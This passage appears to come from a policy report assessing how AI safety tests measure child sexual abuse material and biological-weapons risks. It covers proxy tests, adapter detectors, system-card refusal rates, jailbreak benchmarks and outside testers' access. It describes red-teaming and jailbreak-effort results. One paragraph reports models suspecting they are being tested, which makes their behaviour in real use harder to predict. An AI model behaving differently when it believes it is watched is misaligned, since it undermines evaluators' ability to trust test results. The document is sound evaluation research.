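If testers write easier requests than offenders do, a chatbot could refuse every test request and still fail on those that offenders use. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, list 15 unsolved research problems and warn that testers' prompts may not reflect how offenders behave. Offenders also change their methods quickly, so a fixed set of requests soon goes out of date. Most organisations have no lawful access to examples from offenders, and no public benchmark exists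 for systems that detect harmful prompts and images involving child sexual abuse.

Refusal-only tests work badly for image generators because a generator that fails to refuse produces an illegal picture. A developer could avoid this by disconnecting the generator and testing only the filter that screens users' requests. That would be a sensible test of the filter, but it couldn't show what the generator would draw when a request got through.

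### A child wearing glasses

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied the removal of pictures of children from an image generator's training data, in the hope that the generator cannot draw a child at all. Removing only abuse images isn't enough, because a generator that has seen ordinary pictures of children and pornography involving adults may be able to combine the two.

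The researchers couldn't lawfully test whether the generator could produce abuse images, so they tested whether it could produce images of a child wearing glasses. Both combine a child with something the generator can learn from pictures of adults. If removing children from the training data prevents the generator from producing images of children wearing glasses, it might also prevent it from producing abuse images.

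The researchers first tested how well pictures of children can be removed from training data. They tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in two collections of captioned pictures, and the best found 94% of them. Developers train image generators on billions of pictures. If 50 million of those showed children, 3 million would remain at that rate.

They then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets and tried to produce a child wearing glasses. Human raters judged the results. The measure of safety was how many prompts someone would need to get such a picture with high probability. If each prompt succeeds with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

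1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Filtering made the picture harder to obtain, but 12 or fewer prompts were still enough to get it with "high probability". If that means 95%, each prompt must have succeeded at least 22% of the time, which is too often for the safeguard to count as strong.

The filtered generators did produce children who looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered ones. Counting successes alone would have missed this, because a picture of a toddler and one of a 17-year-old both count as successes. Filtering also made the generators worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

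Anyone who can download a generator can also train it further. Creţu and colleagues found that further training on pictures of children removed nearly all the protection that filtering provided, and that this can work even if the filtering was perfect. They conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to generators that a company keeps on its own servers and none to those that anyone can download.

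The glasses test is good evidence that removing most pictures of children doesn't stop a generator from combining a child with something else, but much weaker evidence of how many prompts an abuse image would take. Child-safety organisations recommend removing children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. The comparison with glasses is fairly close for a generator trained that way, since it has seen plenty of both glasses and sex. The test would probably overstate the danger if the developer had also removed the sexual content, or if a commercial product checked each picture before showing it to the user.

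If the filtered generators had never drawn a child with glasses, the result would have been harder to interpret, because some other combination might have worked. Creţu and colleagues point out that nobody can try every possible prompt, or prove with current theory that a generator is secure.

### Auditing image generators without making images

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, specialises an image generator by adding a small file called an adapter. People make adapters for watercolour styles, particular faces and much else, and share them on public websites. Some offenders make adapters to produce child sexual abuse material, so they don't have to rely on what the generator learnt from its developer. A website that hosts adapters has to decide whether to accept each one, but it can't lawfully generate a picture to test whether an adapter produces this material.

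*What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier method that detected lawful subjects without generating images. It was right more than 90% of the time in tests on 320 models trained for the study and 771 from online communities. But it needs a few example pictures of each subject, so it can't be used for abuse material.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Gaussian probing that gets round this problem. The paper, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Boston University and the child-safety charity Thorn, came out in April. A WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, announced the method in July.

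An image generator normally turns random noise into a picture step by step. Gaussian probing gives the adapted generator random noise but no prompt, records the network's internal activity over several steps, and never converts the result into a picture. Averaging these recordings over many noise samples produces a fingerprint of what the adapter has changed. A simple statistical classifier then learns from labelled examples which fingerprints belong to adapters made for abuse material.

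Most of the development work used ordinary pictures and adult pornography. The final test used real adapters made for child sexual abuse material. Authorised organisations held these adapters, and the researchers never possessed them. The adapters worked with three popular generators: 18 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 with SDXL and 74 with FLUX. The comparison set contained about 1,000 adapters from CivitAI, a public sharing site, some for ordinary content and some for adult pornography.

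The method caught every abuse adapter. The press release calls this "100 percent accuracy", but the figure covers only the abuse adapters. The method also wrongly flagged 4.2% of the ordinary adapters for FLUX and under 1% for each of the other two generators. It flagged a few per cent of the pornographic adapters too, but these can't all be counted as mistakes because some of their makers may have used abuse images.

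Detecting every adapter in a small sample doesn't rule out misses in a larger one. If the adapters were independent random draws, the results would rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8% for SDXL and 4% for FLUX. They probably weren't random, since the organisations could supply only adapters that someone had already found. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that their results show a separation in the data they had, and they don't claim near-perfect detection in everyday use.

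False alarms could be a bigger problem for a website. Suppose people upload 100,000 adapters, 100 of which are for abuse material. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method would flag all 100 and 999 harmless ones, so only one flag in eleven would be right. At 4.2%, about one in 43 would be right. A moderator couldn't settle the doubtful cases by generating pictures. The website could still refuse every flagged upload, which would be hard on innocent users but far better than hosting the abuse adapters.

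The classifier might also have learnt something irrelevant. On CivitAI, for example, makers of pornographic adapters tend to use different training settings from makers of ordinary ones, and a classifier could learn to recognise the settings. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with lawful material and found that Gaussian probing mostly responded to the content of the pictures, though less clearly for SDXL. They couldn't run the same test on abuse adapters. If a few offenders had made most of the 126, the classifier might partly have learnt those offenders' habits.

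Outsiders can't easily check this because the researchers don't disclose where the abuse adapters came from or how anyone verified them. They have a good reason, since those details could help people find the adapters, but readers have to rely on the team and its partners.

The method also tests for something narrower than some of the publicity implies. In the press release, Suriyakumar says the method lets websites and the police test whether a model is "capable of generating CSAM". The paper tests whether someone has specialised a generator for that purpose. It leaves open whether the method could work on the original generators, and it doesn't cover combinations of several adapters. A generator with no adapter might still produce abuse images in response to a jailbreak.

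### Screening adapters by apparent age

The UK AI Security Institute published a related method in the same month. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) read the numbers stored in the adapter file without running the generator. For each part of the generator that an adapter changes, they calculate the main direction of the change. This direction should reflect what the adapter has learnt to draw, while the size of the change depends more on how it was trained.

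The researchers used no abuse adapters. They tested for apparent age instead, using 300 adapters they had trained on computer-generated faces of children, young people or adults. Their classifier separated the three groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It also made no confident errors on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and landscapes, which rules out a rate of such errors above about 0.5% on similar material.

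This classifier detects whether an adapter draws children, not whether it draws abuse, so it might flag a children's book illustrator's adapter with great confidence. Africa and colleagues didn't test adapters that combine children with sexual content, and they say their results don't guarantee success on them. A website would need to combine the age result with a test for sexual content, and nobody has yet shown how well that combination would work.

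In one of their tests, a method that looks for unusual adapters, without having learnt from examples of different ages, did no better than guessing at picking out the age adapters (0.49). This suggests that the choice of substitute matters a great deal, since a detector may completely miss a harm if its training examples don't include something similar.

They also re-ran Gaussian probing on their own lawful adapters, where it scored 0.967 for apparent age. This is a useful check by a different team, but it doesn't confirm the results on abuse material. They found two moderately effective ways to evade their detector but didn't publish them, just as the MIT team kept some details private.

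### Which substitutes have been checked

The table compares the five designs. "Abuse adapters" are those made to produce child sexual abuse material.

| Test | What testers observe | What they assume | Likelier error | Check against the real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Correct choices on biology questions close to the hazard | Knowledge leads to dangerous help | False alarm, for a chatbot that refuses well | Partial: its makers tried 122 more sensitive questions on two models |
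| Refusal-only text test | Whether the chatbot declines | Any other answer gives real help, and the requests resemble real ones | Biology: false alarm. Child sexual exploitation: false comfort | Not established |
| Child wearing glasses | How many prompts it takes to get the picture | Sexual content combines with a child about as easily as glasses do | False alarm, if the developer also removed sexual content | None |
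| Gaussian probing | Activity inside an adapted generator | New abuse adapters resemble the known ones | False alarm, when screening many uploads | Yes: Suriyakumar and colleagues tested 126 abuse adapters |
| Screening by apparent age | Numbers in the adapter file | Apparent age can stand in for abuse material | False alarm, for lawful adapters that draw children | None |

Only Gaussian probing has been tested on real abuse adapters, and its own designers ran that test. They didn't check what images the adapters would produce, since that would have meant generating them. The partial check on WMDP compared one set of exam questions with another, so it didn't show whether a high-scoring model would help anyone build a weapon.

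A buyer wants to know how often a finished product will produce an abuse image when someone tries to get round its safeguards. None of the three image tests measures this, so none could fill the gap in a jailbreak benchmark. The adapter tests check for files that users have added to a generator, and the glasses test used generators that the researchers had trained themselves, without a commercial product's filters.

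An authorised tester could measure how well a substitute test predicts the results of a real one. If British ministers make the regulations that the technology testing defence needs, an approved organisation could run both the glasses test and a real test on the same ten image generators. It could then publish only the correlation between the two sets of results, without releasing any images, prompts or product names.

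With only ten generators, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95, so the glasses test could be anything from a rather poor guide to an excellent one. Even a rough estimate like this would be an improvement, because nobody has published one.

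## Closed tests by developers, governments and specialist organisations

AI developers test their own models on both harms before release, and some let governments or specialist organisations test them too. Outsiders don't see the prompts in these closed tests, and they usually don't see the answers either. Testers can also do things that a public benchmark doesn't allow, such as questioning a version of the model that the developer hasn't trained to refuse. Developers publish some of the results in system cards, the documents released with a model that describe its abilities, safeguards and test results.

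Biology gets far more space than child safety in the most detailed of these documents, but most of the biology material covers what a model knows and can do. Much less covers whether the model refuses, which is what a jailbreak benchmark measures.

### Two harms in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has over 200 pages. About 16 describe tests on biological and chemical weapons, and about two describe tests on child safety. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters that block much biological work. Mythos has looser filters, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can access it directly.

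For many of the weapons tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, because a refusal would have looked like a lack of knowledge. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with it and rated how much it helped, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (as good as a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. The three chemistry ratings that Anthropic describes were further apart. Two specialists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it a 0.

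The specialists also found serious mistakes, including figures the model had guessed. People who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while others included them in their plans. The model may therefore be less useful to a novice than the expert ratings suggest.

Anthropic compares this evidence with two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1. It does not treat the model as having reached CB-2, because the model produces few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that take expertise to notice.

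Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, commits the company to run such tests and publish the findings. Child safety comes under its usage policy, alongside subjects such as illegal drugs and surveillance. Anthropic doesn't say why child safety gets so much less space. One good reason would be that abusing a child takes little expertise, so there is less capability to measure.

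Anthropic tested child safety in two main ways. It sent single harmful requests in seven languages and counted the answers that didn't help with the harm. It also had another Claude model play a user who gradually steers a long conversation towards something harmful, and counted the conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. It ran both tests through the API, which businesses use to build products, and on its consumer site claude.ai, where the model also receives standing safety instructions.

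| Model | Single requests, API | Single requests, claude.ai | Long conversations, API | Long conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 99.89% | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | — | 89% (± 5) | — |

Over the API, Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately in about one in six long conversations, although the single-request results alone would suggest that the problem was solved. The difference between the models in these conversations is within the margin of error, so the problem isn't specific to the newest one.

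The perfect score on claude.ai is less conclusive than it looks. If the ± 6 is an ordinary 95% margin, Anthropic ran about 140 conversations over the API. No failures in 140 independent conversations would rule out a failure rate above about 2%. But the simulated users follow a limited set of scripts, so the conversations may not be independent. In a different test in the same card, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each scenario. If it did the same here, and the result depended entirely on the scenario, the perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

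Anthropic ran all these tests without the extra filters and monitoring it applies to the finished product, so real users would probably see fewer failures. The 84% is still relevant to businesses that use the API, because they have to write their own safety instructions, as Anthropic encourages them to do.

Some of the failures involved specific detail about grooming. Anthropic argues that this detail would not meaningfully help offenders because books and leaflets about protecting children contain it too. That may be true, but nobody appears to have tested it. For biology, Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much the model added to what people could already find, and it could ask child-safety specialists to do the same.

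Anthropic also tested whether the model would help build systems to generate or distribute child sexual abuse material. A small number of responses gave some technical assistance, but Anthropic doesn't report that number or the total number of responses. Claude produces only text, so the card includes no test of whether Claude can generate abuse images.

Anthropic gives more information about how often Mythos 5.1 refuses on child safety than on biology. It ran long conversations about biological weapons too, and reports that over the API Mythos 5.1 did worse on them than Mythos 5. But it presents the result in a chart with other subjects and doesn't describe what went wrong. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 an improvement on biological weapons conversations and no real change on child safety.

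Anthropic grades each subject by its own rules and warns against comparing scores between subjects, so a reader cannot conclude from the scores that Claude handles one of the two harms better than the other.

### Other developers' cards

Judging by somewhat older cards, other developers have also given more attention to biology. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, had a long section on biology, with several capability tests and outside testers, but just one line on sexual content involving minors, in a table of refusal results. Google published a separate report on severe risks, including CBRN weapons, with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. For child safety, Google said the model had met the company's internal launch thresholds but gave no score.

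xAI's card for Grok 4, also from August 2025, gave scores on several biology tests but no separate rate for child sexual exploitation. Meta's card for Llama 4, from April 2025, is an exception to the pattern only because it gave so little. It named both harms as critical risks and published a rate for neither. All four companies have released newer models since, so their current practice may be different.

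OpenAI's cards also tend to be much shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" by comparison. He would like every developer to run every test that any of them runs. This would be very useful to buyers, who can't now compare Google's "met the threshold" with Anthropic's 84%. But developers would have to share their prompts with competitors, who could then train on them.

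### Filters built for one harm

A system can be much safer in one category than another partly because developers build some safeguards for a single harm. Refusal training usually covers many subjects, but a classifier is a separate program that does one sorting task, such as telling dangerous biology from harmless biology. It can check the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both, and block what it classifies as dangerous.

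In research Anthropic published in 2025, filtering with classifiers aimed at CBRN weapons cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

But there is no particular reason to expect a filter for weapons to work on anything else. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of jailbreak prompts about biological weapons and 20% of those about child sexual exploitation. Its developer adds a filter that stops 95% of the harmful answers about biological weapons. The rate for biological weapons falls to 1%, while the rate for child sexual exploitation stays at 20%.

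The separation isn't always complete. Anthropic found that adding its production safeguards, including the classifiers for cybersecurity, reduced how often the model assisted with systems for making or distributing abuse material. This makes sense because both cyber misuse and building such systems can involve writing software that the developer wants to block. The same classifiers can't be assumed to catch advice on grooming.

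Developers also change filters after release, sometimes by a lot. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, to stop it turning away legitimate users. The filters still blocked work in virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports another cut in November, with Fable 5.2 blocking about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

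Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The number of blocks can't confirm that, because it falls both when a filter raises fewer false alarms and when it misses more dangerous requests. To tell the two apart, someone has to send the same dangerous prompts to the old and new filters and publish how often each one blocks them.

According to Help Net Security, when Fable 5.2's filter blocks a biology request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 5, instead of a refusal. A jailbreak tester who didn't know this would record the answer as Fable's and might count Opus 5's success or failure as Fable's too.

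Access also depends on who the customer is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos. A result for Fable is therefore weak evidence of what an employee of a vetted laboratory could get from Mythos. Vetting should keep most dangerous people out, but no jailbreak benchmark measures that protection.

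For child sexual abuse material, the best-established specialised safeguard is image matching. A program compares each picture's hash with the hashes of abuse images that people have already verified, so a company can check pictures without keeping a library of abuse images itself. Unlike the hashes that protect written answers, picture hashes can be designed to stay similar after a small change, such as resizing.

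Companies can use matching to clean training data and screen the pictures that users upload. Matching recognises only known images, so it is unlikely to catch an entirely new one from an image generator. The child-safety charity Thorn therefore offers both matching and classifiers that flag suspected new images, according to its service guide, *Protect your AI model from misuse*. It also offers a text classifier to find training data that could lead to unwanted model behaviour.

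A buyer cannot learn from any of this how a chatbot will respond to a written request about abuse, because a company could check every uploaded picture against the best available list and still sell a chatbot that gives advice on grooming.

### Knowing virology and helping in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known specialist test of what models know about practical virology. SecureBio, which also built BioTIER, developed it with the Center for AI Safety and published the first results in April 2025. Its 322 questions, many with pictures, are about problems that come up in virology laboratories. The person or model taking the test has to pick every correct statement from a list, and a partly right answer scores nothing.

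Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's September card.

Anthropic treats the human average as the level at which a score becomes notable. Its recent models score so far above that level that Anthropic can no longer use the test to tell when a model has become dangerous. Small differences between the models' scores also mean very little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider either change meaningful.

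The questions are private and, like those in WMDP, measure knowledge rather than refusal. A model that knows an answer might still be no use to a beginner, who has to describe the problem correctly and then carry out the advice by hand.

Hong and colleagues tested this possibility directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

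Only four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its strongest result was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

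This is better evidence about real-world help than any exam score, because the participants had to do the work and were compared with another group. It suggests that chatbots from mid-2025 gave novices a modest advantage at most. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the complete process. It also did not test experts, who might benefit more from a chatbot, and the models are now more than a year old. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

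Developers have newer but weaker evidence. Anthropic and an outside organisation, Frontier Design Group, tested Mythos 5.1 by asking five teams to use it to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant specialist from those of teams with a general microbiologist. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view said the task would have been impossible without the model.

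Participants are poor judges of this, since none of them tried the task without it. Also, only five teams took part, and protecting a crop is a different task from building a weapon. An advantage of the exercise is that Anthropic could describe the task openly.

Later exercises were larger. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's November card, which describes two scenarios with 16 participants each. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model seems to save a lot of time, but no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably wouldn't work.

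Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed the company's mind. The complaint is fair, because a company that decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the results can always find a reason to release the model. However, models can pass fixed limits long before anyone thinks the danger is serious, as happened with the virology test. Anthropic could at least say in advance which combination of results would change its decision.

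Governments have published a little about how well biological safeguards resist attack. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two unnamed models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests. The experts took about 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

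Seven hours is a big improvement and would probably stop a casual attacker, but it is about one working day for an expert. A time like this is hard to combine with a benchmark's unsafe-response rate, because the time measures how much effort a jailbreak takes and the rate measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds.

The table groups the main closed tests by what they measure. "Refusal" includes safe answers that redirect the user. The two child-safety results are for Fable 5.1, accessed through the API.

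| Test | Harm | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Biological weapons | Capability: knowledge | Mythos 5.1 58%; human experts 22.1% |
| Anthropic's specialist ratings | Biological weapons | Capability: help as judged by experts | Median 2 out of 4 |
| Hong and colleagues' trial | Biological weapons | Real-world help to novices | 5.2% completed the tasks with chatbots, 6.6% without |
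| AISI's search for universal jailbreaks | Biological weapons | Refusal: effort needed to overcome safeguards | About 10 minutes for one model, over seven hours for a later one |
| Anthropic's single requests | Child sexual exploitation | Refusal | 99.90% |
| Anthropic's long conversations | Child sexual exploitation | Refusal under gradual pressure | 84% |

None of these tests measures whether a chatbot gives real-world help to someone who wants to abuse a child. An experiment like Hong and colleagues' would be unethical here, but investigators who examine offenders' devices could, for example, record how often a chatbot's answer contributed to an offence.

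### What the child-safety industry publishes

Companies do test for child sexual exploitation, and they can hire specialists to do it. Very few of the results reach the public.

In July 2026 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, published *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*. It recommends that testers imitate what offenders do, in several languages and over several steps, and update their tests as offenders change their methods. Where the law forbids a direct test, it recommends lawful substitutes chosen with the help of child-safety and legal experts. The Coalition concedes that this limits what testing can reveal.

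The Coalition also tells companies to prepare for tests that produce illegal material by accident. It says companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or the relevant authority, and it has written a standard form for these reports. The form explains that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that the police don't waste time looking for one.

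Much of the advice covers how outsiders should read the results. A company that reports more failures than last year may have a worse model, or it may have tested harder and got better at spotting failures. The Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts (a 50% failure rate) than in 10 million (0.005%). It worries that companies will test or disclose less if critics punish them for high counts.

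The worry is reasonable, and a company that looks hard for failures deserves credit. But the Coalition represents the industry whose results are in question. Its own example shows that a company could avoid the confusion by publishing the number of attempts next to the number of failures, and saying whether people or a program wrote the attacks. The Coalition asks for transparency about methods but sets no minimum for what a company should disclose, and it publishes no results from its members.

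Thorn offers companies testing by its own specialists. It describes stress tests based on different types of offender, followed by recommendations for reducing the risks. An unnamed client says in the guide that three months of this work identified "model limitations and policy gaps related to child safety". Readers don't learn which model was tested, how many prompts Thorn used, how often the model failed or whether the client fixed the problems.

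A testing service usually has to promise confidentiality, or no company with a bad model would hire it. The guide nevertheless advises developers to publish safety benchmarks and allow independent audits. Thorn could partly follow this advice without naming clients by publishing the median failure rate across all the models it tested in a year, before and after the recommended fixes. Readers would then know how serious the problem was and whether paying for tests reduced it.

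### Checking a test that nobody else can see

Closed tests are reasonable because some prompts are too dangerous to publish and outsiders can't test a model that isn't publicly available. Developers sometimes report unfavourable results from these tests. Anthropic, for example, published the 84% and said that Mythos 5.1 had got worse on some subjects. But outsiders have to take much on trust, including the choice of prompts, the grading and what was left out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses its models' risks and safeguards at greater length, but the public version is redacted.

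An outside tester can help if it has enough time, independence and access. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, reports that it had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and received no payment. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

Those terms are fairly typical of a friendly arrangement, and METR deserves credit for publishing them. They also mean that Anthropic, the company under examination, influenced the wording. A reader can't tell whether it corrected a typing error or softened a conclusion. METR could address this by also publishing its first draft, with any dangerous details removed.

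An outside test may cover only one question about a model. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that external evaluators including METR and Frontier Design tested the model. METR looked only at whether the model was speeding up AI research, and did not assess risks from child sexual abuse material or biological weapons. Anthropic names no outside tester for the child-safety results in the September card for Fable and Mythos 5.1.

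Testers may also get a different model from the one customers use. According to Zvi, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. A capability test on a stronger version would overstate the released model's abilities, which is the safer error, but a refusal test on an early version could err in either direction because later training can make a model stricter or more compliant.

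Even the right model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its measured refusal rate will be higher than its rate in real use.

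Outside testers can lose access to new models. AISI usually tests the most advanced models before release, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

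On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro's article appeared. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same range, before its release.

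AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer once it was on sale. But by then it would have been too late to influence the release, and ordinary customers can't get a helpful-only version. The American authorities may have run good tests in the meantime, but British officials and the public would have had to rely on whatever those authorities chose to share.

The Trump administration soon withdrew its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times and based on a Telegraph story of 11 October. The companies were then allowed, but not required, to share new models. AISI did get access to Anthropic's next model, which is behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security lists AISI among the organisations that tested the model before the November release.

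British law lets ministers set up a scheme to authorise tests for child sexual abuse material, but an authorised tester would still need a model to test. If a developer can refuse to provide one, it can do so repeatedly, whether or not its reasons are good.

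## What scores on other categories say about the missing ones

When a system has no published scores for child sexual exploitation or biological weapons, a reader might try to estimate them from its scores on hate, fraud and violence. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark offers a way to check such estimates, because it tested child sexual exploitation and a general weapons category alongside nine others, with the same systems, attacks and judge. A reader can see how well the scores in the other nine categories predict the scores in those two.

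Results on the nine other categories were a fair guide to how often the systems failed under attack on child sexual abuse material and biological weapons, but a poor guide to how much the attacks weakened the systems' safeguards. These results are averages over eight systems, so they are weak evidence about any one system.

### Eleven categories in one test

Maple and colleagues chose popular models by ranking the open-weight chat models on one hosting service by recent downloads and taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. They wanted ten but lost two when the service changed its catalogue. The remaining eight were three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and five larger ones.

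Each system received the 24 seed prompts in each category plain, then again under each of 11 attacks, giving 192 plain responses and about 2,100 attacked ones per category. Because the plain and attacked prompts make the same requests, a difference between the two rates can't come from one set containing more harmful requests.

| Hazard category | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
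|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
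| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Overall | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Child sexual exploitation had the lowest rate of any category under attack. The rate for weapons came close to the average, but only after rising 14 points, the second-largest increase in the table.

Maple and colleagues attribute the pattern to attacks stopping systems from recognising requests they would otherwise refuse. A low plain rate means that systems recognise the request and refuse it, so attacks raise the rate most in the categories with the most refusals. That fits the figures, since the plain rates span nearly 19 points and the attacked rates only eight.

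It also means that a category's rate on plain requests is a weak guide to its rate under attack. Intellectual property and self-harm both had a rate of 14.06% on plain requests, but their rates under attack were more than six points apart. Most published results on child sexual abuse material and biological weapons, such as BioTIER's refusal rates for biology, come from plain requests.

### Leaving out the two categories

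Suppose MLCommons had omitted child sexual exploitation and weapons, as many benchmarks do. The averages would have changed as follows.

| Categories | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |
| The nine others | 12.56% | 19.17% | 6.61 |
| Child sexual exploitation and weapons | 4.43% | 16.32% | 11.89 |

The attacked rate would have been 19.17%. A reader who assumed the missing categories had about the same rate would have overestimated theirs by roughly three points, a small error on the cautious side.

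The resilience gap would have misled her more, since she would have seen 6.61 points when the gap for the two missing categories was 11.89. The attacks multiplied the unsafe rate by about 1.5 in the nine categories and by about 3.7 in the other two.

A regulator could easily underestimate failures under attack this way. Suppose the regulator has results without attacks for the two gravest categories, with an average failure rate of 4.43%, but has results under attack only for the other nine. Adding the 6.61-point gap from those nine gives a predicted failure rate of about 11% under attack, but the measured rate was 16.3%.

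Omitting the two categories would have changed the headline rate by only half a point in this run, but nobody could have known that without testing them.

### What the total could have been

Without those tests, the only certainty would have been that each missing rate lay between 0% and 100%. The full attacked rate is the average of all eleven:

full rate = (9 × 19.17% + child sexual exploitation rate + weapons rate) / 11

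The full rate would have been 15.7% if the systems had never failed on either missing category, and 33.9% if they had always failed on both. The nine published results are compatible with any rate in between.

Equal weights are hard to defend because they count help with a biological weapon the same as help with a defamatory article. But giving the missing categories more weight widens the range. In the table below, the other nine categories each have a weight of 1, and the weights for the missing two are only illustrative.

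| Weight of each missing category | Their share of the total | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | Rate with the measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 15.7% | 33.9% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 40% | 11.5% | 51.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 69% | 5.9% | 74.9% | 17.2% |

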